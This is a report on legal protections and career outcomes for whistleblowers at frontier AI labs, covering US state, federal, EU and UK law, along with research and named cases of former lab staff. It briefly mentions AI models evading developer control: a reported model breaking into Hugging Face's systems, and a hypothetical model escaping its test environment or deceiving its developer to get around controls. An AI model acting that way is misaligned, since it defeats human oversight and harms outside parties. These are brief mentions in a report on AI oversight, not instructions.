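The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out an autonomous cyberattack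 or evading its developer's control.

The other ground is that the developer has broken SB 53. The California Legislature's digest of the bill lists this as a separate ground, although Sayidali and colleagues describe the law as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. This ground may prove the more useful one, because large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who sees the lab skip a test it promised to run can report that without predicting how many people might die.

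Even then, the employee is protected only for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The US government's AI testing centre appears to count as a federal authority, so taking a result there would probably be protected. METR does similar work, but private evaluators are not on the list, so taking the same result to METR would not be protected.

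Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) covers a letter in which House Democrats, citing The New York Times, describe a warning raised inside OpenAI. Two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before one of those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Whether SB 53 covered such a warning would depend on the employees' responsibilities and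 what they believed the consequences might be.

SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. If a lab fires a covered employee for making a report, that employee can bring a claim. The law also forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, which should make such a term unenforceable in an exit agreement signed on the last day. But someone who writes to the Attorney General three months after leaving would have to persuade a court that "employee" includes them. The federal trade-secret immunity and Rule 21F-17 apply to any individual, so they cover former employees too.

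### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves protection against retaliation to the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. Section 740 is better for AI workers than California's general whistleblower law. It covers former employees and many individual contractors, and it protects reports of any activity the worker reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

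Section 740 protects disclosures to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes Congress, state legislatures, elected local bodies and their individual members, as well as regulators, courts and police. A worker covered by New York law could therefore take a safety concern to a member of the New York City Council. Before going to a public body, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. Exceptions include cases where the worker reasonably fears that the employer will destroy evidence or that there is an imminent and serious danger to the public.

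Illinois has a frontier safety law too, but its general Whistleblower Act protects workers independently of that law. Since January 2025, the act has also protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, made to a government agency or inside the company. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality, and Illinois is now an exception too.

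Laws regulating frontier AI can strengthen whistleblower protection even when they do not mention it. A lab that kept quiet about a dangerous incident in 2024 may have broken no law, in which case most state whistleblower statutes would not have protected an employee who reported it. Once a state requires labs to report such incidents, keeping quiet may be a violation, and the state's general whistleblower statute then applies to an employee who reports it.

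### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The 2019 EU Whistleblower Directive covers much more than any of the American laws. It protects workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and showed a breach of an EU law the Directive covers. A breach includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. Article 87 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, extends the Directive to breaches of that Act. Before then, an employee had to show that the conduct also broke another listed body of law, such as product safety or data protection. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, so concealing an incident could count as a breach.

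Employees may report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. The Directive also protects them when they go public, on one of these conditions:

- They have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is three months, or six in justified cases for an authority.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
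- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little prospect of working, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

The Directive's preamble includes giving information to the media, elected officials and civil society organisations among its examples of making it public, so an advocacy group is a possible recipient in the EU. A private tip is less certain to qualify, because the operative text defines public disclosure as making information available "in the public domain". The Directive also overrides confidentiality terms and trade-secret claims if the person reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. National laws put these rules into effect, and a California employee dismissed by a California manager would have trouble using any of those laws.

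British law matters most to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the concealment of any of these. The danger does not have to be illegal or catastrophic. Any part of an agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure is void, and tribunals have allowed claims over disclosures made after the worker left the job.

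The conditions become stricter as the information goes further from the employer. A worker can tell a lawyer while getting legal advice without meeting any further test. To tell a "prescribed person", a body or individual on an official government list, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that person's remit. Members of Parliament are on the list. Britain has no dedicated regulator for frontier AI, so the worker has to find a listed body whose remit fits.

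Disclosures to anyone else, including an evaluator, an advocacy group or a newspaper, face the strictest rules. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, including who receives it. The worker must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the loss of evidence. A separate provision drops that last requirement for an "exceptionally serious" failure. A tribunal would probably view a careful disclosure to an expert evaluator more favourably than a bundle of documents sent to a campaign, although the Act could protect either.

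### The same incident told to six recipients

Suppose a researcher tests models for dangerous abilities at a private lab in California. A model gets out of its test environment and into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt. The lab shuts the model down, tells nobody outside and carries on training, although it said in its published safety framework that it would pause after such an event. The researcher has a four-page internal report, one page of which describes a secret testing method.

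The researcher can reasonably suspect that the lab broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. It is less clear whether the lab also had to report the incident. An escape that injures nobody is a "critical safety incident" only in limited circumstances, such as when the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In every row of the table, the researcher reports in good faith and reveals no more than necessary. The rows for New York, the EU and the UK show what would happen if the researcher worked there and reasonably believed the incident met the local test.

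| Law | Lawyer | Regulator | Legislator | Private evaluator | Advocacy group | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence | Probably, in confidence | No | Doubtful, even as a go-between | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | Only the SEC, on securities law | No | No | No | No |
| Section 7 (labour law) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
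| California section 1102.5 | No | Yes | Yes, in testimony to an inquiry | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Attorney General or federal authority | Unclear for Congress; no for state legislators | No | No | No |
| New York section 740 | No | Yes, normally after telling the employer | Yes, normally after telling the employer | No | No | No |
| EU Directive | Not a reporting channel | Yes | If the conditions for going public are met | Unlikely if private | If the conditions for going public are met | If the conditions for going public are met |
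| UK law | Yes | Yes, if prescribed | Usually, if an MP | Under the strictest rules | Under the strictest rules | Under the strictest rules |
| Main exposure in California | Small, if the lawyer keeps it confidential | Dismissal, then a slow claim | Loss of trade-secret immunity in a public session | Dismissal and a contract claim, unless the access agreement allows it | Dismissal, contract and trade-secret claims | The same, with larger damages once the secret is out |

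A lawyer is the least risky person to talk to first, and the risk is lower than the lawyer's column suggests. The lawyer has a professional duty to keep the conversation secret, so the lab may never learn of it, and the lawyer can remove the page on the testing method before anything goes to anyone else. Privilege does not protect everything from a subpoena.

Under British and European law, a researcher who tries an official channel first may gain the right to go public later. American law mostly doesn't work this way. A researcher who tells the California Attorney General, waits six months and then calls a newspaper is protected for the first disclosure but has none of the protections in the table for the second. If the lab then dismisses them, it will say it did so because of the newspaper disclosure, and the outcome will depend on what each side has to prove.

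No American statute in the table names advocacy groups as recipients. Section 7 offers the only real protection for disclosures to them, and it covers complaints about work. The claim that few statutes protect disclosure to an advocacy group is therefore right for safety concerns in the United States, but too strong for Britain and the EU, where such a disclosure can be lawful if the conditions are met. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project among the bill's sources, but the law would not protect an employee who took a safety report to either of them.

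The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang shows how this works in practice. Constantin reported that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October 2026 about "apparent whistleblowers" whom the company had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. The group was Redwood Research, where their contact, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at the time. The three say they never gave confidential company information to anyone outside. If so, their best defence is that they broke no rule, and they may have made no disclosure that a whistleblower statute could cover. If they did share sensitive information, as OpenAI says, neither federal nor Californian whistleblower law protects disclosures to Redwood. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. If that promise covered sharing it with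 outside groups, it would give OpenAI's staff more protection than the law does.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced his bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose any of the following:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
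- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

Under the bill, a reasonable belief would be enough. In the Californian example, the researcher would not have to identify a broken law or show that more than 50 people might die, and the server engineer would have the same protection as the safety tester. But the bill would not change the right-hand side of the table. It would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the worker or the problem, but not disclosures to evaluators, advocacy groups or reporters.

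A worker would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

Doubling lost pay may not cost a lab much, because AI researchers often find work quickly. A researcher on $400,000 a year who was unemployed for 18 months would be owed $1.2 million before interest, but one who found a job at the same salary after a month would be owed about $67,000. Unvested shares could be worth far more than either sum, but the bill doesn't mention them, so the researcher would have to claim them as compensatory damages or under the clause that allows "any other appropriate remedy".

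The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two organisations supported it in a letter to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

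In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless a senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Published accounts do not appear to name an objector. At about that time Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, used an objection to block a different AI bill, Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked one another's bills that week, including one on children's online safety.

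Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its best chance of passing before then is as part of the defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain because the parties disagreed about total spending and Iran. In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the defence bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The whistleblower text also has to compete with other additions for a place in that bill, including new limits on chip exports.

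If the bill fails, someone will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill with three Democratic sponsors in the Senate should do at least as well in the new Congress as in this one. However, it will have to start again in committee, and it will still need Republican votes because 56 are not enough to overcome a filibuster.

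### New York City's proposal to pay whistleblowers

Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers no reward. In New York City, Council Speaker Julie Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers who report a violation a share of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council considered the proposal at a hearing on 5 October 2026 as part of a package of AI bills, and does not appear to have passed it since.

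The SEC has paid whistleblowers for more than a decade, and gives them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Rewards can persuade people to report when a ban on retaliation would not, because the money compensates them for damage to their careers even when nobody can prove that the employer caused it. Labs may reasonably worry that rewards would also encourage speculative reports, or tempt employees to let a problem grow until the fine is larger.

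The sums may be too small to have either effect. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. If New York City collected a fine of that size and paid the SEC's top rate of 30%, the whistleblower would receive $300,000, while Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk. The city can share only what it recovers, so it could pay rewards only when it has the power to enforce the rules that were broken. A California city would find it hard to copy the idea because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

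### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress could also remove protection by overriding state law with federal law, which is called preemption. The main proposal began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft's first title would impose a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The safety provisions are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July.

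For whistleblowers, SB 53 is the law most at risk, because its protections apply only to frontier developers. General statutes such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 are probably safer, because they apply to every industry and the draft would preserve general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Workers would be better off if the final text also named employment law.

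The general statutes could still become weaker. If Congress cancelled the state duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, an employee in California would have fewer violations to report under section 1102.5. If Congress replaced them with equivalent federal duties, as the FRONTIER Act would, the section would still protect employees who report breaches, because it covers federal law too. Preemption would therefore hurt whistleblowers far more if Congress didn't replace the state duties, even if the law never mentioned whistleblowers. The original draft of the Great American AI Act also included its own whistleblower protections.

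Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that in November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict, and that Obernolte had not agreed. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to identify and challenge state AI laws they consider onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53's protections stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

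### The arguments over broader protection

Supporters of broader protection say that many of the risks that worry lab employees are not yet illegal, so statutes that require a suspected offence don't protect employees who report them. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. That employee might have had no federal protection, because the federal law that uses the "substantial and specific danger" test covers only government employees. They add that courts have applied that test for decades without requiring a catastrophe before someone may speak. Excluding outside recipients would also be a problem because few regulators have the staff to judge whether a test on a frontier model went wrong, while an evaluator such as METR does.

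The strongest argument against protecting disclosures to outside groups is security. A lab's internal report may explain how to get past a model's safeguards or describe an unpatched flaw, and a well-meaning employee may not recognise which details are dangerous. Regulators have secure systems and legal duties of confidentiality, but a small advocacy group may have neither, and a foreign intelligence service would find it an easier target than the lab. A law protecting disclosure to any outside group would also have to define "outside group", and a competitor or hostile government could set up an organisation that met the definition.

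Labs can also argue that broad protection would make them less safe. If any researcher could lawfully pass on test results, managers would show the results to fewer researchers, and there would be less of the open debate that catches mistakes. The danger test is also hard to apply because serious people in the field disagree about whether all frontier training is dangerous. On one reading of the test, almost any employee could claim a reasonable belief in danger at almost any time, and a poor performer who expected to be dismissed would have a reason to file a report first.

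These objections are much stronger against expanding who can receive disclosures than against expanding what disclosures can cover. Grassley's bill would let employees report dangers that break no law, but only to officials and people inside the company, so it would create little of the security risk. The word "specific" should also exclude a general fear of AI, though judges would have to enforce that limit. New York has applied a similar test to private employers since 2022.

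Unlimited protection is harder to justify for disclosures to evaluators and advocacy groups. British law offers a workable model, since protection depends on whether the employee tried an official route, how serious the matter was and whether the recipient was a reasonable choice. An American version could exclude model weights, working exploits and weapons information altogether. The drawback is that an employee would not know whether the choice of recipient was reasonable until after the disclosure, possibly years later when a judge ruled on it.

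## What speaking out does to income and career

An employee who makes a lawful disclosure and wins a retaliation claim may still be unable to find another job in the industry. Studies of other industries suggest that whistleblowers usually lose their jobs but often recover much of what they lost later. AI researchers who criticised their labs between 2024 and 2026 seem to have done better, but there are few of them, most had scarce skills, and several left only months ago.

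### Research on whistleblowers in other industries

The best-known study is by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), who examined fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that the companies' own management did not reveal, auditors about 10% and the SEC about 7%.

The economists found 27 cases in which the person who spoke up was an employee. Ten of these people hid their names. Of the 17 who were identified, 14 (82%) lost their jobs, quit under duress or saw their responsibilities change significantly. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town to escape harassment. The 82% includes people who quit or whose responsibilities changed, so it is not a dismissal rate. The sample is also small enough that two more or two fewer people with these outcomes would change the figure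 by 12 percentage points.

Financial rewards clearly made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In health care, where the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such lawsuits were not available. Whistleblowers in three of the settled cases received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, while a researcher who reports a dangerous model has no comparable prospect of a reward.

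*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a newer and much larger study by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers who had filed False Claims Act lawsuits. More than a third of the allegations described a dismissal, about 16% described harassment, and 21% described no retaliation. These figures come from people who were suing the company. The researchers also looked up 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site to see what happened next. On average, they found a new job in about a year. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About a third changed industry.

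The researchers also found that whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower ($5,500 to $6,500 a year) than that of colleagues who had held similar positions at the same firm. The gap remained ten years after the lawsuit. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers lost little. The income figures appear to be based on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. If so, a whistleblower whose salary halved but who stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

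These results are compatible because the 82% figure describes what happened in the old job and the 52% figure describes the next one. A whistleblower in these industries could expect to lose their job, spend about a year finding another and then earn somewhat less than before.

Older survey figures are worse. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for people considering speaking out, cites a law-journal article reporting that 69% of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64% said employers had blacklisted them. The numbers appear to date from a survey in the 1990s, and people with bad experiences were probably more willing to answer it.

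All of this research has trouble with the people it cannot see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees discover something seriously wrong:

- 60 say nothing, because they expect to lose their jobs if they speak;
- 25 tell a manager, who fixes the problem;
- 5 settle with the company in secret;
- 10 go public, and 8 of them lose their jobs.

Of the 40 who spoke up, between 20% and 33% lost their jobs, depending on what happened to the five who settled. A researcher who works from lawsuits and press reports sees only the last ten and concludes that 80% of whistleblowers lose their jobs. But if the 60 who stayed silent were right that they would have lost their jobs by speaking, the share for the whole group would have been between 68% and 73%. Dyck and his colleagues warned about the silent group, whose absence from the data makes speaking out look safer than it is. Leaving out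 the problems that managers fixed quietly makes it look riskier.

### Jobs after leaving a frontier lab

Most AI critics resigned, so they gave up their jobs before their employer could react. Dismissals are rarer and usually disputed. Fortune (2024) described Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, as "reportedly fired for leaking information". OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 is still in dispute.

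Current staff can apparently voice general fears without losing their jobs, at least at Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon after he resigned. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports support from staff at several AI companies, including former colleagues of Coxon. None of them appears to have suffered for it. But they were describing a danger that Anthropic's chief executive also talks about. An employee who accused a lab of hiding an incident could not count on the same tolerance.

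Lab staff also fear that other labs will refuse to hire them if they speak out. No public evidence shows that the labs share a blacklist, and some critics have found work at a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic in the same month that he resigned from OpenAI, and Markov was already working there when he accused Altman of lying to employees. But Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, and a company may be more willing to hire a rival's critic than its own. *'We need more time'* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before going to METR. Those offers came before he spoke publicly, so they do not show how either company would treat a known critic. Coxon's case would be more informative because he has accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, but he does not seem to have applied to another lab.

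Blacklisting is hard to prove because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down. In *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, Eisenstadt and Pacella (2018) argued that many whistleblowers face retaliation again when they look for work, and that federal law largely ignores the problem. California's section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish an employee for a protected disclosure made in an earlier job, but it is less clear whether this protects applicants the company never hired.

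Critics also narrow their own choices. Coxon considered moving to a safety role at Anthropic, according to Mint, but decided that even that would make him "complicit in the race". A researcher who takes that view rules out jobs at every frontier lab, including the best-paid ones. Others leave AI research altogether. Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, and his resignation letter, covered in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, concerned several global crises as well as AI. The Wall Street Journal's account of Coxon's departure, carried by To Vima, mentions a safety researcher, evidently Sharma, who left Anthropic to study poetry. That career change should not be counted as a penalty for speaking out.

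The table covers 13 people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and then criticised the company or warned publicly about the industry. They include Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig, who both left OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported Adler's departure, and Hitzig left in the same week as Sharma left Anthropic, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) is the source for Bilal Chughtai's plans. City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings* covers Dex Hunter-Torricke, who ran communications at Google DeepMind.

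| Person | Left | Since then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, early 2024 | Criticised OpenAI's position on a California safety bill; no later employer announced | Fortune |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | AI Futures Project; board of Apollo Research | Fortune for the exit; the two organisations |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, spring 2024 (dismissed) | Founded an investment firm | Fortune for the exit; his own statements |
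| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic | Fortune for the exit; his own announcement |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies | His own announcements |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, late 2024 | Independent writer on AI safety | Fortune for the exit; his newsletter |
| Dex Hunter-Torricke | Google DeepMind, October 2025 | Non-executive member of the UK Treasury's board | City AM |
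| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Left to study poetry | To Vima |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | No later employer announced | Entrepreneur |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, August 2026 | METR | The Indian Express |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | METR | His own essay |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Invited to testify to New York City Council; no new employer announced | Mint |
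| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, by September 2026 | Planned to help more people work on reducing AI risk | DNA India |

Eight of the 13 are publicly known to have a new position or work for themselves. Only Leike went to another frontier lab. The list favours people whom journalists already found interesting, so someone who criticised a lab, failed to find work and moved home would probably not be on it. It also gives no salaries, so it doesn't show whether anyone took a pay cut.

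The 2026 departures are too recent to show a lasting effect on income or career. Yaël Eisenstat, who ran election integrity work at Facebook, published an article in 2019 that accused the company of letting political operatives mislead voters. She says her career then stalled for years, according to HR Grapevine's *Whistleblowers blow whistle on consequences of whistleblowing* (2025), but this might not have been apparent three months after the article.

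### Legal costs and Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

No frontier lab appears to have sued a former researcher for warning the public about AI safety. The fear of being ruined by legal action comes mostly from other disputes, especially Meta's with Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook policy director.

Facebook fired Wynn-Williams in 2017, and she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and a requirement to settle disputes through private arbitration instead of in court. Meta says she accepted $780,000 (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress, and that Meta would not let her claim back business costs of more than $300,000 until she signed.

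Meta obtained its order against her from an emergency arbitrator in March 2025, just as her memoir, *Careless People*, came out. The order also bars her from promoting the book, which stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

Accounts of the $50,000 penalty differ. Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer* repeats Haigh's description of it as a fine for each breach of the order. PPC Land, citing Wynn-Williams's court complaint, describes it as liquidated damages, a sum demanded for each breach of the severance agreement without proof of the loss it caused. PPC Land's account is more precise and probably right. Meta is also seeking further damages and the proceeds of the book, and in March 2026 it asked the arbitrator for an extra $1,500 per violation. No arbitrator appears to have awarded the money yet, but at $50,000 each, 16 breaches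 would cost her more than the whole severance payment.

In June 2026 Wynn-Williams asked a federal court in California to lift the order and cancel the agreement. She says in her lawsuit that Meta sent people to her public appearances to photograph her and objected when she sat silently on a festival panel with other critics of the company (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). Meta replied that she was using the legal process to sell books and that an arbitrator had already found that the memoir breached her agreement.

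In September the judge ruled that the former Facebook executive had waived her right to challenge the order in court because she had participated fully in the arbitration for more than a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). A former lab employee in the same position should ask a lawyer at the start whether to contest the arbitration itself, because they may lose the chance to go to court by answering the company's claims there.

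The case resembles the position of a dismissed researcher who takes severance, agrees not to disparage the lab and later wants to write a book. It is a poor guide to what would happen to someone like Kokotajlo, who signed no such agreement when he left.

### Public attacks, visas and private life

Meta also attacked Wynn-Williams's credibility. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the emergency order confirmed that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published" (Fortune, 2025). But a company can enforce a non-disparagement clause without proving that the criticism is false, so the arbitrator did not need to decide whether the book was accurate.

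Coxon had to deny that his warning was a marketing stunt, because sceptics suspect that talk of extinction makes AI products sound more powerful. He was also open to fairer criticism. Fortune's headline on Huamani's report suggested that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, when he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure would make it do later. That concern is reasonable but narrower than his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. Critics give a company less to attack when they state exactly how long they worked there and what they saw.

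For employees on work visas, losing a job can mean leaving the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsoring employer, change status or leave. The average whistleblower in the study by Dey and colleagues took about a year to find a new job. No AI lab critic appears to have said publicly that they lost their immigration status by speaking out, but public accounts would not include people who stayed silent for fear of this. Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reports that a judge in a case about layoffs seemed unwilling to block the dismissal of most of the 26 workers who had sued, but wanted to look more closely at four on work visas who might suffer irreparable harm.

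The evidence on health and friendships is thin. Dey and colleagues found no meaningful social harm, but they measured it through divorces, legal records and traffic violations, which would not show depression or the loss of a friend. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, died in November 2024, about a month after he publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute, and no reliable evidence links his death to his criticism.

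Friends in the field can support a decision to leave or disapprove of it. Engels said that some of his friends and family found his move to METR strange. Before Coxon resigned, he met Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was the right decision. Someone without such contacts, or whose whole social circle works at the lab, would probably find leaving harder.

### Whether evaluators and nonprofits soften the loss

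Timnit Gebru is the main precedent for a critic who builds a new institution. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from several foundations. Google fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months after Gebru left, and Mitchell later joined Hugging Face.

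Both women were already prominent researchers, which probably protected them. Similarly, Dyck and his colleagues found that half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were already on a list of the industry's top performers, compared with about 10% of the other analysts who covered the same companies. Exposing the fraud did not make them more likely to lose that standing. Kokotajlo and Brundage also had reputations and contacts before they started or joined nonprofits. An unknown engineer with the same complaint would find it harder to raise money.

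The most direct way for a safety researcher to keep working is to join an evaluator such as METR. Benton and Engels can study much the same problems as before, and neither seems to have been out of work for more than a few weeks. This spares them the year of unemployment that whistleblowers elsewhere face, but a nonprofit has no shares to give, so even one that matched a lab's salary could not replace the equity. Few such employers exist, and most need the labs' cooperation, so they have a reason to be wary of an applicant whom a lab accuses of leaking.

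People outside safety research have more openings than the table suggests. An interview Qureshi published on the Effective Altruism Forum describes surveys in which organisations working on major risks named operations and communications among their worst hiring shortages. Operations includes management, accounting and recruitment, so people who did that work at a lab could do it for a nonprofit. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin also wants more investigative journalists, advocates and well-informed people who can explain what the companies are doing. Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive, criticised the industry and still obtained a public appointment, though he had previously worked for Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk and was not a typical employee.

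Few nonprofits employ chip engineers or salespeople, so a vacancy in operations is of little use to those who want to stay in their profession. They would have to change occupation or apply to ordinary technology companies, where a reputation for criticising an employer may count against them. Contractors who label training data have even less to fall back on, with lower pay, no equity and fewer contacts. If the pattern in the fraud lawsuits holds for AI, these workers will lose more by speaking out than the researchers whose resignations make the news.

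## Choosing a public route: letter, court brief, testimony or a new job

Former employees who are willing and able to speak out still have to choose how. Between June 2024 and October 2026, Kokotajlo signed two open letters, joined a court brief and testified to New York City Council. People who sign a letter can ask a company to change its own rules or ask an official to step in. Those who join a brief present an argument to a judge, and those who testify have to answer questions. Other former staff take a job at an outside evaluator, where they hope to learn what the companies have not published.

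### The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the seven who gave their names, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The six anonymous signers were four current and two former OpenAI employees. The prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

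The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to tell governments what they know about the risks. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

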